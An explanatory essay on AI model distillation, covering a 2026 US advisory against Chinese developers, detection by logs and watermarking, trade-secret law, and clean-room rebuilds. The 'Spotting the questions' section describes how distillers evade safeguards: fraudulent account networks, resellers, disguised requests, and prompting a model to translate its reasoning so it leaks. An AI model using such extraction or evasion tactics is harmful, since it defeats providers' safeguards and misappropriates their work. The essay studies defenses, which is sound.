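On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The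 agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In July, a White House official had already accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The advisory names the models each company targeted, but some of its dates conflict. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have queried them by the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

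China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded the next day by urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to self-reliance (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). She also said that she had not read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Elon Musk admitted in court this year that xAI had "partly" distilled the models of its American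 rival OpenAI, according to Beck Reed Riden.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published counts are consistent with both views. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but only a little over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. If each of those exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek got about 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which it says it trained V3. That is far too little to have supplied the model's general knowledge. But the Shanghai researchers got a large gain from about ten thousand well-chosen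 examples, and Anthropic could count only what it caught on its own service. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the answers, which only the accused companies can do.

### Spotting the questions

When Birch trains with a remembered recipe, all the evidence is on Birch's computers, but with distillation, Alder has a record of every question. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and traffic that rose and fell together. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that hit their usage limit at once, and for subscriptions with more traffic than one person could generate.

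Distillers adapt to efforts to block them. Just Security describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defenses had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. One defense is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as asking the model to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. A service with 50 million honest requests a day could still block up to 50,000 of them. That is tolerable when the penalty is a refused answer, but too many to treat every flag as proof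 of theft. The rate of missed attempts matters just as much but is harder to measure, because a developer can't count attempts it never noticed.

Even perfect logs would prove only that Birch queried the model. Musk testified that it is standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI", and testing a model against a rival's answers produces the same kind of traffic as distilling the rival's model. Beck Reed Riden asks how an owner could prove that the answers were used for training rather than to compare the two models.

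### Marking the answers

Alder could look for its own answers inside the student. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) described a way to mark them in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each word, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into preferred and other words, and the model leans slightly toward the preferred ones. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count. If the key prefers half of the vocabulary, a text of *T* words written without the mark should contain about *T*/2 preferred words. A text that contains *G* of them gets the score

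*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

A score of 4 or more turns up by chance about once in 30,000 texts. A 200-word answer with 130 preferred words scores 4.2.

A student model trained on marked answers picks up a weak preference for the same words. Suppose Birch's model uses preferred words 52 percent of the time. No single answer would reveal this, but 10,000 words would contain about 5,200 preferred words and score 4. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) detected such traces with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5 percent of the student's training text was marked. Their test required the suspect model's weights. If Alder could only send prompts to Birch's model, its test would be weaker, so it might need a court order to get the weights.

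Translation can easily remove the mark because it replaces the words that carry it, and the Shanghai researchers translated their answers for ordinary reasons. Code and mathematics, which distillers seem to want most, are hard to mark because there is often only one correct next symbol. Birch's model could also test positive for an innocent reason, if Alder's customers posted its answers online and Birch collected them along with the rest of the web. Alder's strongest case would combine the mark with logs of requests for the same material from Birch's accounts.

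The US agencies recommend a cruder method, in which developers subtly alter their models' answers whenever they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get the altered answers too.

### Whether an answer can be a secret

Trade-secret law does not clearly forbid copying a model's capabilities through its answers. In May 2026, Beck Reed Riden found no published decision that directly addressed the question, and no American developer appears to have sued any of the six companies since the September advisory.

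A single answer is unlikely to count as a secret, because Alder sold it to a customer who is free to publish it. OpenAI's terms have given customers ownership of the answers they receive. Alder would have to argue that the secret is what produces the answers. Its strongest claim would be that Birch tricked the model into revealing reasoning that Alder deliberately withholds from customers.

Alder's broader claim is that the secret is everything its model has learned, which Alder lets people consult but never hands over. Birch would answer that it bought a product and studied how it behaves, which is lawful reverse engineering. Alder could reply, following Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden, that reverse engineering traditionally targets a finished product, while distillation extracts the underlying abilities, which the owner chose not to release. But Alder did release the model's behavior,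 which is what the student model imitates.

*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is the most helpful precedent for Alder. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although each quote was public, the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many by machine could be misappropriation of the compilation, because no human could have gathered that many. It compared this to photographing a secret that is visible only from the air. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the quotes came straight out of Compulife's database, so 43 million of them amounted to a copy of part of it, while sixteen million answers do not reproduce any of a model's weights.

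Alder must also show that Birch used improper means. The federal statute's examples include misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. Alder's terms might forbid customers to train a competing model, but that isn't a promise to keep the answers secret, so breaking the terms may not be enough. False names and disguised locations look much more like misrepresentation. Birch would then be in a worse legal position if it used thousands of fake accounts than if it broke the terms under its own name, although the student model would be equally good either way.

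Alder could plead other claims as well:

| Claim | Alder's argument | Birch's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Birch accepted terms that forbid training a competitor on the answers | The terms bind only the account holder, and copyright law may override them |
| Fraud | Birch lied about who and where it was | Alder received its price for every answer |
| Computer hacking | Birch came back under false names after Alder had banned it | Alder sells access to the public, and misusing permitted access is not hacking |
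| Copyright | Birch copied Alder's text to train on | Nobody may own machine-written text, and the student copies behavior |

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, but it can fail. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed X Corp.'s suit against Bright Data, a company that scraped public posts, partly because some of the claims conflicted with copyright law. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that a White House memo described both the hacking statute and the Defend Trade Secrets Act as inadequate against large-scale distillation.

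Developers argue that without some protection, rivals will copy research the developers paid for. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of a bill on distillation, thinks competitors can keep up by spending 5 to 10 percent as much. But a broad rule could also restrict ordinary research and let each company write its own trade-secret law by changing its terms of service. It would also be awkward for American developers to argue for such a rule while they defend lawsuits from writers and artists whose work they used without permission.

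### What Congress has proposed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection by late July. 何 reports that critics think the bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service and want it to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against every company on the bill's proposed list of offenders. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

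Harrigan's bill, introduced in October with the Democrat George Whitesides, would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). As these accounts describe them, neither bill would let Alder get a court order against a student model.

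### What an order could reach

The collected answers are files, and Alder has a copy of each, so an examiner can search Birch's storage for matches. A simple search would miss translated or rewritten answers. Deleting the collected answers achieves little by itself, because Alder still sells answers and Birch could ask the same questions again through a reseller. The order would also have to bar Birch from using Alder's service, directly or through anyone else.

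Deleting the answers doesn't change the student model. Courts usually award money for a breach of contract, and a judge would need a strong reason to order a product destroyed as well. If Alder wins on trade secrets, an order against "derivatives", like Judge Lin's against Xuechen Li, could plausibly cover the student. So could the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording. The usual objection is that the answers might be a tiny part of what the student learned from.

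Birch may have a cheaper way to comply. Distillers often train a model on the answers only after its main training is finished, as the Shanghai researchers did. If Birch saved a copy from before that stage, it could start from that copy and repeat only the last stage with lawful data, for a fraction of the $80 million cost of a full run. This would be exact removal, provided that Birch can prove from its logs that the saved copy was never trained on Alder's answers. If Birch had mixed the answers into the main run, it would have to start training again from scratch.

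A judge measuring Birch's head start should ask which other models Birch could have used as a teacher. Some developers release models whose licenses allow distillation. Birch's unfair advantage is then only how much better a student of Alder's model is than a student of the best model whose license allows distillation.

Birch may also have used the student to write examples for other models. These examples contain no sentence that Alder's model wrote, and any watermark would fade with each generation. *Subliminal Learning* suggests that an examiner could not safely clear even the examples unrelated to tax if the later models started from the same weights as the student. Its experiments on language models showed preferences and malicious tendencies passing this way, but nobody knows how much professional skill would. An order covering everything the student wrote would be safer, but Birch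 could obey it only if it had kept track of that output.

Outsiders are harder to reach. Suppose Birch publishes the student model, and a startup builds a product on it without knowing where it came from. The startup is liable for using a trade secret only if it knew or had reason to know of the misappropriation. Beck Reed Riden doubts that this rule, designed for secrets that pass between identifiable people, fits weights that anyone can download. A warning letter from Alder might give the startup reason to know, but Alder would first have to find the startup.

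Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would instead stop the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers, along with "derivative models" that others substantially derive from those models through distillation or other methods, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Suppliers would need to know which models theirs came from. A lineage test would not help them, because a distilled student can start from weights unrelated to its teacher's.

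## Rebuilding with a clean team

If a court makes Birch give up its models and the code it built on Alder's, Birch will want to replace them, and Alder will suspect that the replacements also use its secrets. Birch could try a clean-room rebuild, in which people who have never seen the disputed material rewrite the product. Software companies use this method mainly to avoid copyright claims. It protects them less well against trade-secret claims, because the instructions the clean team works from can contain the secret.

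### How a clean room works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A specification team studies the original program and describes what it does, such as which inputs it accepts and what it returns. The team leaves out the code itself.
2. A reviewer checks the description and removes anything that comes too close to the original.
3. A building team writes a new program from the description. Its members have never seen the original, and their computers cannot reach it.
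4. Questions and answers pass through the reviewer in writing, and the company keeps every message, draft and test result.

The legal reference site Digital Law Online explains that programmers who have not seen the original code cannot copy it, even unconsciously. The records let the company prove later that its programmers did not copy. Programs that do the same job often contain similar passages, and dated drafts can show how the programmers arrived at theirs.

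### Computer Associates v. Altai

The method's reputation comes largely from a dispute about mainframe software. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM computers. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into the form each operating system required. In 1984 a programmer named Claude Arney left for a competitor, Altai, and took ADAPTER's source code with him. He wrote a similar component for Altai, called OSCAR, and copied about 30 percent of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER, according to a case brief, *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*. Altai sold products containing OSCAR until 1988, when Computer Associates found out and sued.

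Arney admitted the copying, and Altai started a rewrite. The company kept him out of the project, locked away his copy of ADAPTER and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR. They received a description of the operating-system services that Altai's main program needed. Altai wanted to keep whatever Arney had written himself and replace only what he had copied, so the programmers did not start from scratch.

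Altai had to pay $364,444 for the copied version. In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the rewritten version did not infringe copyright. It used a three-stage test. A judge first breaks the older program into levels, from its general purpose to its individual lines. At each level, the judge sets aside whatever copyright does not protect, including ideas, public-domain material, and features that efficiency or the computer's design dictates. The judge then compares only what is left with the newer program. The two programs offered similar lists of services, for example, but the operating systems largely determined what those lists had to contain.

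Computer Associates had also sued over trade secrets. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit first rejected that claim, then sent it back to the trial judge in an amended opinion in December 1992. It reasoned that the rewritten program might still contain secrets Arney had brought with him, even though it contained none of the protected code, and that Altai had made it knowing what he had done. Computer Associates eventually lost because it had sued too late under Texas law, so no court decided whether the rewrite used its secrets.

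### How a specification can carry a secret

Copyright protects the way a programmer writes code but not the method behind it, which can be a trade secret. Suppose Alder's code doubles the number of examples in each batch whenever the model has stopped improving for 2,000 steps, and this rule is one of Alder's secrets. Birch's specification team could state the rule in its own words, and the building team could write original code that follows it. The new code would not infringe Alder's copyright, but Birch would still be using the secret.

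Writing the specification can also be unlawful. Reverse engineering is lawful, but if Birch's specification team reads source code that Alder's engineer stole, it is already using Alder's secrets to develop a product.

If Birch instead asked the people who know the secrets to write only a list of things to avoid, the builders would learn Alder's settings from any forbidden settings it listed. Birch would be safer writing the specification from public documents, customers' requirements and its own records from before the engineer arrived, because people who know the secrets would then have no say in what it contains.

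### Motorola v. Hytera: the theft and the verdict

Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, tried to present its rebuild as clean while keeping exposed people involved. Judge Martha Pacold describes the attempt in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2025).

Motorola had spent decades developing digital radios, while Hytera had worked on its own for three years without producing a working prototype. In 2007 Hytera's chief executive recruited a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, with shares later worth $2.5 million. Two more engineers followed, one of whom secretly worked for both companies for a time. Those two downloaded more than 10,000 Motorola documents, some in response to specific requests from Hytera about problems with its radios. More than ten years later, over 1,600 of the documents were still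 in Hytera's databases.

Hytera put some of the stolen source code directly into its radios. Small errors in Motorola's code appeared in the same places in Hytera's. Hytera's engineers also altered code to hide where it came from and circulated Motorola's documents with Hytera's logo on them.

Motorola sued Hytera in 2017. In February 2020, after a trial of three and a half months, the jury took about two hours to award Motorola $764.6 million, the full amount it had been allowed to seek. Judge Charles Norgle later reduced this to $543.7 million. He refused to ban the radios permanently, citing the difficulties a worldwide injunction could cause during the pandemic. Instead, Hytera had to pay Motorola $80.32 for every radio it sold and $378.16 for every repeater, a device that relays radio signals.

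Hytera appealed the damages but no longer denied the theft. On July 2, 2024, the federal appeals court in Chicago treated sales outside the United States differently under copyright and trade secret law, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* explains. The Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to conduct abroad if an act that furthers the theft happens in the United States, and Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows. The court therefore upheld the trade-secret award of $407.4 million, including money for foreign sales.

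Copyright could have covered those sales only if Hytera had first infringed in the United States. According to IP Update's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Ltd*, the court thought the engineers had probably downloaded the code from a server in Malaysia. It ordered the trial judge to recalculate the $136.3 million copyright award using only US sales, and it reversed the refusal to reconsider a permanent injunction. If Birch trained its models in another country, Alder would have reason to sue over trade secrets rather than rely on copyright.

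### Motorola v. Hytera: the redesigned radios

Hytera began redesigning its radios in the spring of 2020, shortly after the verdict. It launched the new H-Series in October 2021, and its representatives told American customers that the company had redesigned the radios "from the ground up" in a clean room. Hytera did not pay royalties on them. Motorola objected that the new radios were the old ones with some parts replaced.

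The redesign started from an unreleased version of Hytera's software, about 1.3 million lines long. Andy Grimmett, one of the two consultants who led the project, admitted that Motorola's secrets had influenced this software. He and Cameron McDonald studied the trial record and decided module by module which code had to be removed. Hytera's engineers deleted some of that code and replaced some with publicly available code. When neither was possible, a development team working in isolation wrote a replacement from a specification. Hytera presented evidence that it removed more than 500,000 lines of code and added more than 300,000.

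Only the development team worked in a real clean room, and Pacold found several ways around it:

- Engineers who had worked on the copied radios wrote specifications for the development team. Hytera told them not to rely on any Motorola information they remembered.
- The engineers who deleted the tainted code also wrote new code to connect the replacements to the rest of the program.
- The original tainted version stayed on a server that members of several teams could open.
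- McDonald was supposed to help monitor communication between the teams, but he never visited Hytera during the redesign and did not know what happened inside the company.
- An early planning document said that eight of the features Motorola had claimed as secrets needed no rewriting.

Some changes were also cosmetic. Engineers renamed functions, moved code between files and deleted the revision history, which reduced the number of lines without changing what the radios did.

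Pacold accepted for the sake of argument that people who know the secrets can take part in a rebuild, since somebody has to know what to remove. But they must not influence the new code, and Hytera had failed to prevent that. She objected even more to the starting point, because Motorola's secrets included its software's architecture (how the parts fit together), and replacing the parts one at a time preserved it. Even where Hytera had found its own solution, it had relied on the secrets "to know what problems needed to be solved in the first place."

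In August 2025 she ruled that the H-Series was "substantially like" the earlier radios and held Hytera in contempt for failing to pay royalties on it. Hytera had to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest.

Hytera had a serious argument against this ruling. A court should not hold a company in contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether it broke the order. In 2022 Norgle had declined to add the H-Series to the list of radios covered by the royalty and rejected wording that covered any product based "in whole or in part" on Motorola's secrets. Pacold replied that Norgle had seen no evidence about the new radios at the time, and that a narrow reading would let Hytera avoid the order by making small changes. In 2026 an appeals panel seemed unsure that she was right, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign*.

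Even if Hytera won that appeal, the evidence about its teams would still be a good guide to how contamination happens, because the appeal concerned what the royalty order covered. A product built from a competitor's secrets could fall outside such an order, and the competitor could then bring a new lawsuit.

Hytera might have avoided the dispute by asking for approval first. At the contempt hearing, Pacold interrupted its lawyers to ask why it had not sought more guidance from the court, according to the case headlines in Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al*. An earlier injunction, in a 1983 case about contact lenses, let the defendants ask permission to use a chemical they thought was outside the ban.

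Hytera did ask a court in Shenzhen about its redesign, but it did not tell Motorola or the American judge for more than a year. Judge Pacold ordered it to withdraw that case. According to Motorola Solutions, she then banned Hytera's radio sales worldwide and fined it $1 million a day until it complied. Later that month the appeals court suspended the penalties, finding that Hytera had done all it could to withdraw.

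In October 2025, Motorola said that Hytera still owed $371.7 million on the main judgment and asked again for a permanent ban on radios that use the stolen code. Hytera had pleaded guilty that January in a criminal case over the theft, according to Motorola Solutions' *Legal Actions Against Hytera*.

### Valeo v. Nvidia: removing one engineer's work

A company that catches the problem early may hope to remove what one employee contributed and keep everything else. Nvidia said it had done this with its parking-assistance software.

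Valeo, a French car-parts company, and Nvidia were both suppliers on a driver-assistance project for Mercedes-Benz. In 2021 Mohammad Moniruzzaman left Valeo for Nvidia, where he kept working on the project. Before leaving, he had downloaded Valeo's source code to his personal computer. Valeo's employees recognized their code during a video conference, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). In May 2022 German police searched his home and found Valeo documents pinned to the walls of his workspace. A German court convicted him in 2023.

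Nvidia put Moniruzzaman on leave, cut off his access and reversed his additions to its code. Programmers usually store code in a system that records who made each change, so it is easy to find everything one person added. But if a colleague had read Moniruzzaman's code and then written a similar function, the system would list that function under the colleague's name. The system also keeps older versions, and Valeo argued that Nvidia's engineers could still read them. Valeo also said that Arthur Rajala, who supervised the removal, had learned about its code from Moniruzzaman.

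Valeo's two German suits against Nvidia failed. In the first, the court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed its secrets. In the second, Valeo withdrew its allegations after a neutral expert submitted a report. Valeo also sued in California, where Nvidia asked Judge Noël Wise to end the trade-secret claims without a trial. She ruled on that request in August 2025 in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

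Wise found enough indirect evidence for a jury to doubt that the removal was complete. Nvidia had not used a clean room, and it still had the old code and people who knew about it. Its parking software had "disaster" failures in March 2023 but performed better in June, and some of its functions resembled Valeo's. She noted that using a secret as a starting point, or to learn which pitfalls to avoid, counts as misappropriation.

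Wise let four of the seven secrets she considered individually go to trial. Her reasons for dismissing the other three protect people who change jobs. Valeo's case on those secrets rested largely on Mohamed Elamir, another former employee whom Nvidia had hired. He swore he had not used any Valeo material after he left. Wise would not assume he had used it just because he did similar work, since California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

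Valeo and Nvidia delayed the trial until January 2026 to try mediation, according to Daily Journal's *Valeo, Nvidia delay trial to pursue settlement talks* (2025). They settled in December 2025 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether Nvidia had removed enough.

### What Birch would have to rebuild

A model depends on everything that went into making it, so Birch would have to replace more than one program:

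| What Birch rebuilds | What the clean team can start from | How Alder's knowledge could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The hardware's public manuals and a list of what the code must do | An exposed engineer tidies up an old script and passes it on |
| Training data | Public or licensed text and newly written examples | The team reuses filters, or a model that learned from Alder's data chooses the examples |
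| Training recipe | Published research and Birch's own earlier experiments | Someone supplies "sensible" starting settings |
| The model | New random weights | The team starts from a saved copy of an old model, or trains on its answers |
| Tests of quality | Public tests and newly written questions | The team reuses Alder's private tests, which show what it was trying to improve |

A clean room works best for the training code. Birch can ask its builders for a program that splits a calculation across 10,000 processors and recovers when some of them fail, without telling them how Alder's program does it.

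The data is harder to specify. Alder may have discovered that its model improves most when retired auditors write the examples and explain their mistakes. Telling the clean team to hire retired auditors for this purpose would give it that discovery, even if the team never sees an example Alder bought.

Any specification of the recipe detailed enough to be useful would be the recipe itself. Birch can therefore safely give the clean team only a goal and a budget, such as training the best model it can for $80 million. The team then has to run its own experiments and may end up with a worse model. If Birch shares anything more specific that the engineer remembered, it restores part of the head start that the rebuild should remove.

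Birch also has to replace these items in the right order. If it trains a new model with the old code, the new model benefits from Alder's work, whatever data Birch uses. Hytera began with a system that already reflected the stolen design, and Birch would repeat that mistake by replacing parts of its current training system one by one.

### What can contaminate the clean team

Knowing that something is possible can save a lot of work. Anyone may learn from Alder's published test scores that a model can check tax returns. But suppose Alder reached those scores with a quarter of the usual computing and kept that secret. A manager at Birch who knew this might keep paying to look for an equally efficient method when others would give up after two months. The manager could influence the team's work this way without telling it anything about Alder's method.

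Remembered failures can leak through a reviewer who only approves or rejects proposals. In the earlier example, Alder tried forty changes and three of them helped. The number of possible sets of three is

(40 × 39 × 38) / 6 = 9,880.

A well-chosen yes-or-no question can cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Since 2^14 is 16,384, fourteen answers from someone who knew Alder's results would be enough to identify the right three. Each answer to a real proposal would reveal less, but the clean team might submit hundreds of proposals. So nobody who knows the recipe should be able to approve experiments. An independent reviewer can check that the team followed the procedure without judging whether its ideas are good.

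Implausibly quick success can reveal contamination, as it did in *American Can v. Mansukhani*, a dispute that Pacold discusses. Mansukhani, a chemist, had copied his former employer's formulas for printing inks. After a court banned those inks, he began selling new ones. In 1984 the appeals court held that similarity alone could not justify banning the new inks. The secrets covered only the precise proportions of publicly known ingredients, and he was free to use his own skill. But in 1987 it upheld a ban on the new inks, partly because he had developed them in hours, while his former employer's inks had typically taken years to develop.

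Alder's recipe is a similar kind of secret, so Birch's clean team might lawfully arrive at numbers close to Alder's. Birch's best defense would be a record of the trials that led to those numbers, including the ones that failed.

### When AI writes the new version

In early March 2026, an argument arose over the use of AI to rewrite chardet, a free Python library that detects which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms, as the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy*. The library's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, wanted a more permissive license, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, according to the news site LWN. He had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it and released the result under the permissive MIT license.

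In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Pilgrim objected that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant, because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Neither Blanchard nor Claude was a clean builder. Blanchard had maintained the old version for years, and he acknowledges that Claude already had knowledge of chardet. He also publishes transcripts of every time Claude accessed the old code during the project.

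However, a clean room is only one way to show that nobody copied, and Blanchard could also compare the two versions. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that plagiarism-detection software found an average similarity of 0.04 percent. The article criticizes him mainly for keeping the library's name and repository. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he saw no basis for requiring the old license and that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material that survived from earlier versions.

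Chardet's code was public, so the dispute was about copyright and licensing, and a low similarity score is strong evidence against copying. The same score would do little to clear Birch of misusing a secret. If Birch gave Alder's training code to an AI system and asked for a complete rewrite, the two programs might share no lines and still use the same methods. The rewrite would probably also remove the shared errors that helped Motorola prove its case. Hytera's engineers had to disguise code largely by hand, but an AI system can restructure an entire program quickly and cheaply.

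Alder's secrets could also reach the new code through an AI coding assistant, even if Birch uses it in good faith. An outside company's assistant is unlikely to have trained on Alder's private code. But if Birch had trained its own assistant on its whole repository while Alder's files were there, the assistant might reproduce Alder's techniques in a clean programmer's code. An assistant can also read old files that nobody meant to include, or use notes saved from an exposed engineer's conversations.

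Birch could avoid most of this with a model that finished training before the engineer left Alder. It would run the model in a new account with no saved notes and no access to the old repository, and record every prompt and every file the model opened. Birch could then prove what the model had seen during the project more easily than it could prove what a human programmer had heard. But if someone who knows the recipe writes the model's instructions, the model will build Alder's method into the new code as readily as a human team would.

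## Audits and independent reviewers

Hytera told its customers that its redesigned radios were clean, and almost four years passed before a judge ruled otherwise. An outside reviewer can check a company's work sooner, but only if the company gives the reviewer access. Accused companies have sometimes agreed to such reviews to end a lawsuit.

### How Waymo v. Uber ended

Waymo accused Uber of using lidar secrets that Anthony Levandowski took. In settlement talks in 2017, it asked for at least $1 billion, an apology and an independent monitor to watch Uber after the lawsuit, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management. The companies settled on February 9, 2018, just before the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its self-driving hardware and software. The promise about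 software went further than the case before the jury, which concerned only hardware secrets (Korosec 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*).

Neither company explained how anyone would check the promise, and press accounts differed. SlashGear's *Uber traded a tech audit to lower its Waymo settlement* reported that Uber had accepted an independent audit and paid less in return. ITPro's *Uber vs Waymo* reported that the deal left out an independent monitor. Uber's later disclosure to investors is consistent with both reports. The two companies jointly retained an independent software expert, whose review ended once Uber's software passed. The monitor Waymo had wanted would have continued to check what Uber developed afterward.

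The two outlets also disagree about who made a $500 million proposal that failed earlier that week. ITPro attributes it to Waymo's parent company and SlashGear to Uber. If SlashGear is right, Waymo gave up about $255 million in shares partly to get the review.

In April 2019, weeks before Uber went public, it disclosed the expert's interim finding that some functions in its self-driving software were problematic and others were not. By November the expert had made final findings against Uber. Uber told investors that it would probably have to pay Waymo a license fee or change the software, which could delay its driverless taxis, according to Engadget's *Uber may have to pay Waymo or redesign its self-driving software* (2019). Waymo said the findings confirmed that Uber had misappropriated its software. When the companies settled, Uber's chief executive had said he did not believe Uber had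 used any of Waymo's proprietary information.

Uber chose to change the software. In 2020 it reported that the expert had approved the new design as "embodying no misappropriation of Waymo trade secrets", which completed the review.

The review made Uber change software that the trial would not have affected. But the review took about two years, during which Uber could learn from the disputed functions while it developed others. Neither company has published which functions failed, how the expert tested them or who wrote the replacements. If engineers who knew the old functions wrote the replacements, the new code could have had the same problem as Hytera's.

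### What other companies agreed to

Tesla accepted a much lighter audit in April 2017. It had accused Sterling Anderson, the former head of its Autopilot program, of taking confidential information and recruiting its engineers for Aurora, his self-driving startup. Anderson denied this, and Aurora hired an investigator to search its own systems. Korosec (2017), in *Tesla Drops Lawsuit Against Former Head of Autopilot*, reported that Tesla settled before examining the results. Tesla described the arrangement as "ongoing audits", but it had only until February 1, 2018, a little over nine months, to hire its own investigator for a second audit. Aurora paid Tesla $100,000, which could cover that audit, according to Crosbie, in *Aurora Systems to Pay Tesla $100K After an Unusual Legal Spat*.

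Apple sued the chip startup Rivos in 2022 over engineers who had left to join it. Six of those engineers settled separately by promising not to access, use or disclose Apple's secrets, the law firm Proskauer reported. In February 2024 Apple and Rivos told the court they had agreed on "remediation of Apple confidential information based on a forensic examination of Rivos systems", according to Claims Journal's *Apple is Settling Chip Secrets Theft Case Against Startup Rivos* (2024). Berg (2024), in *Apple, Rivos On The Way To A Deal In Trade Secrets Fight*, took this to mean that Apple would do the examination, but the sentence in the filing does not name the examiner.

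| | Tesla and Aurora | Waymo and Uber | Apple and Rivos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Aurora's investigator, then one of Tesla's choice | An expert whom both companies retained | Not clear from the filing |
| What the examiner checks | Computers and cloud accounts | Self-driving software | Rivos' systems |
| After a bad result | Tesla can sue if Aurora broke the agreement | License fee or redesign, then the expert's approval | Removal of Apple's information |

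Aurora's and Rivos' terms suit cases involving stolen files. Only Uber's terms dealt with a product that might contain a competitor's methods, which is the harder problem for an AI developer.

### How a reviewer works

Suppose Alder and Birch settle, and Birch agrees to a review of its training code. They first have to choose a reviewer they both trust. If only Birch pays the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to please Birch, so the companies could share the fee or let a judge choose. A federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, but may not let one replace the parties' own experts. In the Northern District of California's *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al* (2015), ZWSoft asked for a neutral expert to compare its design software with Autodesk's and decide which code each side would see. Judge Paul Grewal refused and ordered the companies to exchange their complete source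 code within 21 days. He noted that neutral experts usually give their opinions after the parties' experts do.

Alder then gives the reviewer a sealed list of its secrets before anyone looks at Birch's code. Otherwise Alder could wait to see what Birch has and claim it as a secret. Grewal quoted an earlier ruling that warned of plaintiffs who "cleverly specify whatever happens to be there". The list should be as exact as a judge would require.

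The reviewer needs access to the code's full history as well as the current version, because Birch may have deleted a copied function last month. The reviewer also needs to interview people. In the Autodesk case, a former ZWSoft project manager offered to help prove copying but feared ZWSoft would sue him. Autodesk asked Grewal to protect him, and Grewal said he had no power to. A settlement can easily solve this if Birch promises not to punish or sue anyone for answering the reviewer's questions.

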